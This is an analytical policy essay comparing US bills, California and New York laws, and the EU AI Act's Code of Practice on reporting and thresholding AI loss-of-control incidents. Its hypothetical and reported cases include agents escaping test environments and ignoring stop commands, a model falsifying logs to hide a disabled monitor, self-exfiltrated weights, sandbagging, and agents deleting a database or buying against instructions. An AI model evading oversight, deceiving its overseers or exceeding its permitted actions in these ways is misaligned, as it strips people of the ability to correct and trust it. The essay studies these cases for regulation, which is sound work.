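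The exemption for tests in Moran's bill is much narrower than the Kill Switch Act's. It applies only if a test designed to elicit the behavior was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. Developers would therefore have to report behavior in a laboratory test if it reveals how the model is likely to behave with customers. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers, so the duty to report need not depend on the 10^26 computing threshold.

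The bill also has a clause for near misses, which applies when an incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but "fortuity" or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. For example, if an agent is about to enter a water utility's control system and fails only because the utility's server happens to crash, the developer has to report the near miss.

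### Four cases under six texts

Four invented cases show how much the texts differ. In the first, a customer's agent exploits a software flaw, enters another company's network and ignores stop commands for six hours before engineers cut it off. Nobody is injured or deceived. The second case is the same, except that the agent starts a conveyor belt that breaks a worker's wrist. In the third, a model doing routine work for its developer falsifies its logs to hide that it has disabled a monitor. In the fourth, human hackers copy a model's weights, and nobody has been injured as a result. The table shows whether the developer would have to report each case, assuming the law covers the developer and the model.

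| Text | Escape, no injury | Escape, one injury | Deception outside a test | Stolen weights, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York S8828 | No | Yes | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| Original RAISE Act (since replaced) | Only with demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Same test | Probably the same test | Same test |
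| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if six hours amounts to "loss of control" | Same answer | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the two enacted laws, California's and New York's, make reporting depend on the worker's broken wrist. They would require a report of the escape that injured the worker but not of the other, even though the agent did the same thing in both and engineers would learn much the same from each.

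Of the three federal bills, only the Kill Switch Act omits the theft of model weights by people, although it covers a model that obtains its own weights. The omission makes some sense in a bill about shutdowns, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that thieves are running on their own machines, but it is harder to defend in a reporting duty.

### Deadlines, penalties and status

| Text | Ordinary deadline | Maximum civil penalty for failing to report | Latest status |
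|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York S8828 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Still a bill in late November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | $2 million per day | Introduced July 23, 2026; no later action found |
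| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, sooner for imminent or ongoing serious risk | $2 million per violation per day | In committee since June 25, 2026; no later action found |

The daily penalties matter more than the headline amounts. If a large developer stayed silent for 30 days after the deadline, California could seek $1 million, assuming a court treated the silence as one violation. The maximum would be $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under either of the other House bills. California's July 2025 draft set a maximum of $10 million.

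The San Francisco Public Press describes $1 million as California's maximum penalty for causing an event that injures or kills 50 people, and calculates this as $20,000 per life. That misreads the act, which penalizes breaches of the duties it imposes. Other laws govern liability for the deaths.

The Kill Switch Act is H.R. 9917, according to the official U.S. House record. On August 6, Lieu said that Congress needed to get it "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day Moran introduced it, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no amendments. Moran believes a separate reporting bill could move faster than a broad AI package, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

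### A low bar for information and a high bar for coercion

A mistaken shutdown does far more harm than a mistaken report, so a law can reasonably require reports on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before an official can stop a model. The reports also help officials meet the higher standard, since officials can rarely show that a model is dangerous if they have never heard about its earlier, harmless failures.

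Supporters of incident reporting make a similar argument about timing. Governments need to hear of incidents so that they can "intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the same purpose for SB 53, in the analysis that recorded that incidents had been narrowed to those that cause harm.

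The FRONTIER Act follows the pairing most closely. Loss of control alone requires a report, but section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which depends on the casualty and damage count. As an investigative step between the two, the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The department can order this for any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the independent organization doing the assessment finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

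The Secretary can then act quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lapses after 45 days at most unless a final order replaces it. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Disobeying either kind of order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so willfully faces up to 10 years in prison.

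The threshold may be lower than "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, the definition is met if the risk exists now, even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could argue that any model with a serious flaw of this kind qualifies. The developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and a court might agree. Under either reading, the casualty count is the firmer limit, as it is in Anthropic's draft bill.

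The Kill Switch Act uses the same low bar for both purposes. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary can order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the system, even if no one has been injured and no disaster is forecast. The remedy must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while it waits. Disobeying can cost $20 million a day.

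*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a press account reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes this as a power over systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The U.S. House of Representatives text is broader in that it would allow an order after a minor act of concealment, and narrower in that it would not allow one against a model that had done nothing yet, however dangerous its test results were. Section 8 could stop that model before it acted, but could not be used against a proven escape with no prospect of mass harm.

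The pairing does not explain California's injury requirement. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model, so the requirement spares a developer little more than sending a short confidential statement within 15 days. The requirement may have other purposes, such as keeping sensitive security details out of government files or protecting a small office from many trivial reports. The legislature gave neither reason publicly, and it could have addressed the second by limiting the duty to escapes in which the model reached outside systems or resisted shutdown.

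A report that takes little work to file can still harm a developer if the government uses it against the company. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to reports but does not stop the Commerce Department from using one as evidence for an emergency order. This gives a developer a reason to decide that six hours out of control does not amount to "loss of control." Moran's House bill addresses this by barring governments from using submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself.

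Despite that protection, agencies may still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department could argue that a section 8 order falls under this exception.

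## Definitions with no numerical count in EU rules and a Senate bill

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risks", which it defines without a threshold for deaths or damage. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act draws three essential characteristics from that definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

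The Act does set a numerical threshold for which models it covers. It presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers, the EU's term for developers, would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

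### A risk that signatories must always assess

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign it to search for systemic risks particular to their own model. They must also assess four risks whatever the search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

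The Code defines loss of control as risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". Under the Code, these risks may come from a model's misalignment, deception, self-replication or pursuit of power, among other sources.

This definition is broader than the evasion provisions in the American laws because the model need not evade anyone. A stop command that fails because of a software fault could qualify. The word "or" also suggests that losing one of the three abilities is enough, so a model that engineers can switch off but can no longer retrain might count. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible, but this one does not.

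The Code is narrower in another respect because it refers to "humans" and not to the developer or user. If an attacker hijacks an agent and reliably directs it, the case fits the Code's cyberattack category better than its loss-of-control category.

The Code attaches no number to harm, but harm still matters in applying the definition. Under an interpretation clause, signatories are to resolve doubts by considering the probability and severity of harm, along with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Read without this clause, the definition might seem to include a chatbot that ignores one instruction.

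An appendix lists 14 model capabilities that signatories must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Eleven of them bear fairly directly on control:

- evading human oversight
- operating autonomously
- planning or strategizing over long periods
- reasoning about itself, including recognizing a test
- replicating or improving itself, or modifying the environment it runs in
- manipulating or deceiving people
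- automating AI research
- learning new tasks
- using tools
- controlling physical systems
- carrying out cyberattacks

The other three concern weapons of mass destruction, serious infringements of fundamental rights, and the handling of several kinds of media.

The appendix also lists ten propensities, or behavioral tendencies: misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, using capabilities harmfully, lawlessness, harmful resistance to goal changes (listed together with power-seeking), colluding with other AI systems, conflict or poor coordination with them, unreliability, producing false information, and discriminatory bias.

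Signatories need to consider both lists because capabilities and propensities can require different precautions. If a model can disable its monitor when testers tell it to, the developer needs a stronger monitor. If the model disables the monitor unprompted during an accounting task, the developer also needs to find out why.

After identifying the risk, signatories to the Code write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. An estimate can give ranges for the probability and for the harm in euros, or just use a word such as "moderate". For loss of control, each signatory must also set measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The Code lets each company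 choose its threshold, but requires it to measure capability rather than count casualties.

### When a model copies out its own weights

The Act's reporting duty depends on harm. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following harms, as listed by DLA Piper (2025): death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

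One death is enough to meet the definition, so the threshold is far lower than California's for catastrophic risk. But the definition does not mention loss of control or the theft of model weights, and it does not cover a model that escapes without causing any of the listed harms.

The Code's reporting schedule goes further. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

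| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline | Named in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

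Exfiltration means taking data out of secure storage, and the Code expressly includes a model that takes its own weights. The glossary definition covers "access or transfer", so the act may count even if the model doesn't finish copying the weights. Under the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so signatories cannot easily argue that a particular exfiltration was too minor to be a "serious" breach.

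Suppose a model copies its weights from secure storage to another of its developer's servers, and engineers delete the copy within an hour, with no harm to anyone. The schedule appears to require a report within five days, while California would not require one for the copying alone.

A provider could object that the whole schedule concerns serious incidents, and that under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take priority. On that view, the five-day deadline applies only if the copying also causes one of the Article 3(49) harms. The deadline would still have a purpose, since it would require a faster report when a cyberattack seriously damages property.

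The AI Office could answer that the schedule lists exfiltration as a separate reason to report and that the Code says it should be interpreted according to its purpose. This seems the better reading of what signatories promised. But the Code is voluntary, and a fine for failing to report would require a breach of the Act, so the outcome of a penalty case could still depend on the narrower definition.

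*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not resolve this uncertainty because, according to Freshfields, it applies only to high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

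The schedule has no entry for loss of control itself. The customer's agent that entered another company's network and ignored stop commands for six hours would probably be reportable as a cyberattack, even though it injured no one. If the agent had ignored the same commands while working on its owner's files, the developer would have no clear duty to report it. There would also be no clear duty to report the model that falsified its logs to hide a disabled monitor, unless serious harm followed.

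The AI Office can still learn of such events, but more slowly. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss materially undermines the company's reasons for considering its model safe, the company must update the model's safety report and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming the update.

### What the Commission has enforced since August 2026

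The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that has not signed must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

The Commission gained power to enforce those requirements on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines for failings such as inadequate safety precautions can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have a transition period, which Wilson Sonsini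 (2026) advises providers to check.

The AI Office began with requests for information. Mätzler dates the first ones to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which is too late because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

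In September, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report with the Commission after outside researchers found agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems using a German wiki as a message board. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Act may not have required the report, since a cautious company might report an event that falls outside the definition.

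In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about agents that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The request raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts therefore thought the Act did not apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if an escape affected the EU market. At that point the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

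The Code's signatories agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. If the experts are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to report some escapes during testing that the Act does not require them to report.

### The seven limbs of the Senate bill

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, S. 2938, also defines loss of control without a count, but for a different purpose. Under the text of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

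- (A) acts against its instructions or programming
- (B) departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
- (C) changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- (D) operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended
- (E) pursues goals different from the ones they intended
- (F) subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- (G) "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

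The harm requirement appears only in limb (G), not in the words that introduce the list, so the more natural reading is that it limits (G) alone. A developer might still argue that "otherwise" implies that the first six kinds of behavior must be harmful too.

Limb (F) comes closest to the ordinary meaning of losing control. Several other limbs can apply while people remain fully able to stop the system. If a manager tells an AI purchasing agent to order 100 boxes and it orders 1,000, the agent has acted against its instructions, even if the manager cancels the order a minute later. An obvious objection to the definition is that, read literally, it covers ordinary errors.

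The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by a system to deceive its designers or operators. Its two examples are hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A model that deliberately fails a test to conceal an ability meets this definition even if its operators can switch it off.

Both terms fall under a wider category, the "adverse AI incident", which also includes a risk that an adversary will weaponize a system, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The category also includes attempts to carry out any of the listed incidents, so it covers a model's attempt to disable its shutdown mechanism even if a software barrier stops the model from subverting it. Since scheming already includes some attempts, the bill arguably covers an attempt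 to make an attempt.

The Senate bill directs the Department of Energy to set up a program that tests advanced AI systems and collects data on how likely these incidents are. It does not make any of the incidents an offense. The department would report the test results to developers, recommend ways to contain the risks, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

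The bill penalizes developers for refusing to take part in its program. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must join and, on request, hand over materials that can include code, training data and model weights. They may not deploy a system unless they comply. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperates owes nothing under this provision, even if its model subverts every shutdown mechanism in the tests, and the bill itself does not bar the developer from deploying that model.

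### How precise each definition has to be

Apollo Research, the organization behind Stix and colleagues' report, argues that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of "loss of control", although California's SB 53, S. 2938 and the EU Code all address it. A shared definition would make the results of these texts easier to compare, but the texts need not all be equally precise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a similar problem among proposals for reporting systems, whose design choices and policy goals differ and sometimes conflict.

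A broad definition is useful when it only directs a developer's research. Studying an unlikely way of losing control wastes some staff time, but overlooking a likely one may lead a company to release a dangerous model. The Code can therefore list possible sources of risk without deciding exactly when control is lost. It is stricter about the decision to release a model, for which it requires measurable tiers.

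An agency collecting data needs a definition that different testers will apply the same way. Suppose a laboratory runs a model 1,000 times. In 300 runs it edits a file outside its assigned task, and in two others it disables its monitor. A tester who counts every edit as operating beyond the intended scope would report 302 loss-of-control scenarios, while one who treats the edits as routine mistakes would report two. Congress would learn little from either total. The bill calls for standardized testing, so the department could set the counting rules before testing begins and publish a separate figure for each part of the definition.

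Requiring realized harm would defeat the program, because a well-run laboratory test should not injure anyone. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill does not exempt structured tests, and for good reason, since its program would find the evidence in those tests.

A company facing a sanction needs to know the rule before it acts. The dispute over whether a harmless copy of a model's weights is a serious incident matters mainly if the developer doesn't report it and the Commission seeks a fine of 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue.

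The Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses much the same criterion as limb (E) of the Senate bill, S. 2938, but attaches a heavier consequence to it. A disputed result under limb (E) would change a statistic, while the same result outside a structured test could let an official order a shutdown under the House bill.

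## Whether loss of control can have a magnitude threshold

The American catastrophe definitions attach a casualty count to loss of control, while the EU Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill do not. Whether a threshold makes sense depends on whether it measures actual harm, predicted harm, or the size of the control failure. That size depends on how many systems people can no longer direct or stop, for how long, and whether anyone can reverse the failure.

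### Harm and control can come apart

The railway collision described earlier killed 70 people, although the controllers could shut the model down at any time. The customer's agent that ignored stop commands for six hours injured nobody. The collision did far more harm, but only the second incident involved a loss of control.

Even a permanent loss of control may do no harm. Suppose a chess program copies itself to thousands of home computers, and nobody can find every copy. People will never regain control of it, but all it can do is play chess. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the report by Bengio and colleagues, likewise states that an irreversible loss of control over some general-purpose systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

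A death count can measure how badly a loss of control turned out, and a law could coherently fine a developer more if its escaped model killed more than 50 people. But the count cannot be the test of whether control was lost, because an escaped model would then count as under control until it had killed a 51st person.

Forecast harm is also a coherent measure, but a threshold based on it is harder to state. Nobody can know in advance how many people an escaped model will injure, so the threshold needs a probability as well as a number of casualties. It also needs a time period, because a disaster is less likely within a day than within a decade.

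The size of the control failure measures the condition most directly, but it has no single unit. For example, it is unclear whether ten agents loose for one hour are worse than one agent loose for ten. A drafter must also specify whose control counts. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A bank that cannot stop its trading agent, for instance, might still control its trading because it can have the exchange cancel the agent's orders.

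### The case against waiting for casualties

A casualty threshold is met too late to prevent much harm. Engineers can most easily stop an escaped agent in its first minutes, when it has done very little. By the time it has injured 51 people, it may have copied itself to places the engineers can't reach.

The developer may also be unable to measure the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer can see that a model's weights have left its servers but not what happens next, because the harm occurs outside its systems. The people who could assess the harm did not see the weights leave. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that if a rule requires confirmed harm, the chance to intervene may have passed before anyone reports the event.

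Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They call for immediate escalation of three kinds of event, whatever harm has followed: model assistance with a weapon of mass destruction, removal of model weights, and loss of developer control. They borrow this approach from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox.

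They consider such a trigger justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences. The second condition is a forecast of harm, so the rule still depends on magnitude even though it contains no casualty count. Its drafters have judged in advance that a whole class of events is dangerous enough to justify the trigger, so officials need not estimate casualties during an emergency.

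Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. In one, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. They classed this as an alert, which is less serious than an escalation, so their trigger evidently requires more than an agent doing something unwelcome. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

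The words "a single incident" in the enacted American definitions create another problem when harm is scattered, as in the earlier example of a model that kills ten people in each of six cities. Gomez and colleagues contrast SB 53 with the EU's rules on technology failures in finance, which require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar clause, the deaths in all six cities would be counted together.

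### Gradual disempowerment

Combining incidents does not help if control is lost without any distinct incidents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any model escaping.

Their argument starts with two reasons these institutions serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor. Workers spend their wages on what they want, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labor has a reason to represent them.

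If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no model disobeys anyone. Households earn a smaller share of income and so have less say over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

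In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, GDP grows and people may remain wealthy through investments or government payments. People could lose the ability to direct the economy without any casualties or property damage, the two harms in the American definitions. In the severe version, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Many might die, but over years, and nobody could trace the deaths to one incident.

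*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. If failing economies and governments also slowed AI development, disempowerment might stall or end in a collapse sudden enough to resemble a single event.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cases in which people passively cede control, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists gradual disempowerment as an accidental form. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out because it is too uncertain for the paper's method.

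Gradual disempowerment is a good argument against relying on a casualty count, but it doesn't support an event-type definition, because there is no event to name. For slow, continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest that a regulator track a rate and act when it moves abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. They developed the idea mainly for psychological harm from chatbots. To apply it to disempowerment, someone would first have to decide what to track, such as the share of a government's automated decisions that officials still have the knowledge and authority to reverse.

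### The case for a threshold

Without a threshold, a definition can cover trivial failures. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that deleted a company's production database after a user told it to make no changes, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. In both cases, a person failed to "reliably direct" the system, so the wording of the EU Code could apply. Stix and colleagues reject that reading, partly because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and neither failure could have significantly affected the EU market.

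They also warn that a loose definition could encourage "crying wolf". An office that receives 5,000 notices about unwanted purchases may overlook the one about a model copying its own weights.

Supporters of a threshold can also argue that engineers already forecast harm from other hazards. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), which is based on the Hugging Face intrusion, applies a method long used in nuclear power and aerospace. It multiplies the probabilities of five events: the agent cheats to get a better score, leaves its test environment, finds usable access to something outside, keeps that access, and avoids detection. Each probability is conditional on the events before it. The result is the probability of an incident outside the test, so forecasting casualties would also require an estimate of what the agent would do next.

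Risk estimates are much less reliable for AI than for a reactor. An engineer can test 1,000 valves and record how many fail, but nobody can responsibly release 1,000 models to see how many cause a disaster. For this reason, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests a risk score in contained scenarios, including some where an agent undermines its rivals or several systems cooperate to get around a restriction. A score that predicts failures in these scenarios may be less accurate outside them.

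Even when escape rates are measured accurately, two agents with the same rate can pose very different risks. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) separates the rate into how often an agent tries to exceed its permitted scope and how often its environment lets it succeed. An agent that escapes once in 1,000 runs may have tried only once, with nothing to stop it, or it may have tried every time and been blocked by very good security in all but one run. The second agent would be far more dangerous on a poorly secured office network.

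These problems make a forecast uncertain without making it meaningless. They do, however, limit how much a law should depend on a precise estimate.

### A rule for acting on forecast harm

A threshold for forecast harm can take this form:

**Act if P(H > h | E) ≥ p**

Here E is the event, such as an escape, together with what investigators know about it. H is the harm that would follow over a set period, such as the next year, if nobody acted. The magnitude threshold is h, and p is the lowest probability that justifies acting. Someone should act if the chance of harm above h, given E, is at least p. The American definitions of catastrophic risk set h at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage but give no number for p, only the words "foreseeable and material".

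Before an escape, the chance of a disaster caused by one is the chance of an escape multiplied by the chance of mass harm if it happens. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides risk into the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. Once an escape has occurred, only the chance of mass harm remains uncertain, so the risk can rise sharply even though nobody has been hurt.

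The right value of p depends on what the action costs. Suppose the action costs C, harm above the threshold would cause a loss of L, and the action prevents that harm in a fraction r of cases. The action is worth taking if the probability of harm, multiplied by r and L, is at least C, so p = C / (r × L).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose harm above the threshold would cost society $1 billion. A report costs $20,000 in staff time and gives officials a 1-in-10 chance of preventing the harm, so it is worth requiring when the probability of harm is above 1 in 5,000. A shutdown costs customers $50 million and prevents the harm in 8 cases out of 10, so it is worth requiring when the probability is above 1 in 16. A law can therefore require much stronger evidence for a shutdown than for a report while applying the same cost-benefit rule to both.

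In one failure, a highly capable model escapes a test and spends three hours on an outside server before engineers stop it, harming no one. In another, a simple model that runs a warehouse's refrigeration ignores its off switch, ruins $30 million worth of food and injures a worker. This second model cannot write code or leave the warehouse's network. The table compares estimates of what each model could do in the next year if nobody acted, with h set at 50 casualties.

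| Invented estimate | Capable model, harmless escape | Weak model, damaging malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another such failure | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that it then affects a system on which many lives depend | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that engineers then fail to stop it in time | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of more than 50 casualties if they fail | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Overall chance of more than 50 casualties | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
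| Report required (p = 1 in 5,000)? | Yes | No |

A rule triggered by one injury would give the opposite answer for both models. It would require a report on the warehouse, where the danger is largely over, but not on the escape. Neither failure would justify a shutdown, for which p is 1 in 16.

The escape changes the result because it is evidence that such a failure is more likely than the developer might have thought. Before the escape, the developer might have put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2. The overall chance would then have been 1 in 25,000, too low to require a report.

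Whether a report is due also depends on guesses. If the capable model's chance of affecting a vital system is 1 in 100, the overall figure falls to 1 in 2,500 and the report is still due, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, no report is due. A developer that prefers not to report can choose the lower estimate, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. A legislature therefore has a strong reason to decide in advance which events require a report, and to save case-by-case estimates for decisions that justify the effort.

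The rule also ignores how far the harm might exceed h. With p at 1 in 5,000, a 1-in-100 chance of 60 casualties must be reported, while a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million casualties need not be. Yet the expected number of casualties is 0.6 in the first case and 100 in the second. A drafter could correct this by adding a second pair of numbers, such as a 1-in-100,000 chance of more than 100,000 casualties.

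Published values for p are rare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That figure concerns the priority of the whole subject, and it would be far too high as a threshold for reporting a single incident.

### Scales of severity for loss of control

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the damage already under way.

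A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in human extinction. None resembled anything that has happened so far.

Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary of loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They adapted the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They class anything below the boundary as "deviation" rather than loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity.

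Stix and colleagues say that the boundary is not meant to be exact. The 2011 assessment used a much lower figure, $100 million, for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With the line at $1.4 billion, the runaway grid model described earlier would count only as a deviation, because the transformers it burned out were worth $1.2 billion. But the engineers could not stop it, and the loss exceeded California's damage threshold.

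A deeper problem is that the method uses the same dollar estimate for both axes. Persistence, as defined, is partly a measure of control, but estimating it in dollars makes it a measure of harm. The method therefore cannot distinguish a brief, expensive failure from a long, cheap one, although longer emergencies do tend to cost more. The chess program that nobody can remove would score very low on persistence even though it might last forever.

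*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, examines the same problem from the point of view of emergency planners. It finds that there are "no clear thresholds" for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Its definition requires a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", so the definition depends on a forecast of harm. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that developers set and practice escalation procedures.

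RAND also ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The players acted as a committee of senior national security officials and recommended how the US government should respond. In a real crisis, such a committee would need a measure it could use before anyone knew the final damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies incidents by the response they merit. A Class 0 incident merits nothing more disruptive than shutting down one data center. Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as cutting network connections, and Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown, including power. This scheme is circular as a guide to action, because officials must know what response an incident merits before they can classify it. They could avoid the circularity by classifying incidents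 according to what people would have to switch off to regain control, whether one program, a data center or a national network.

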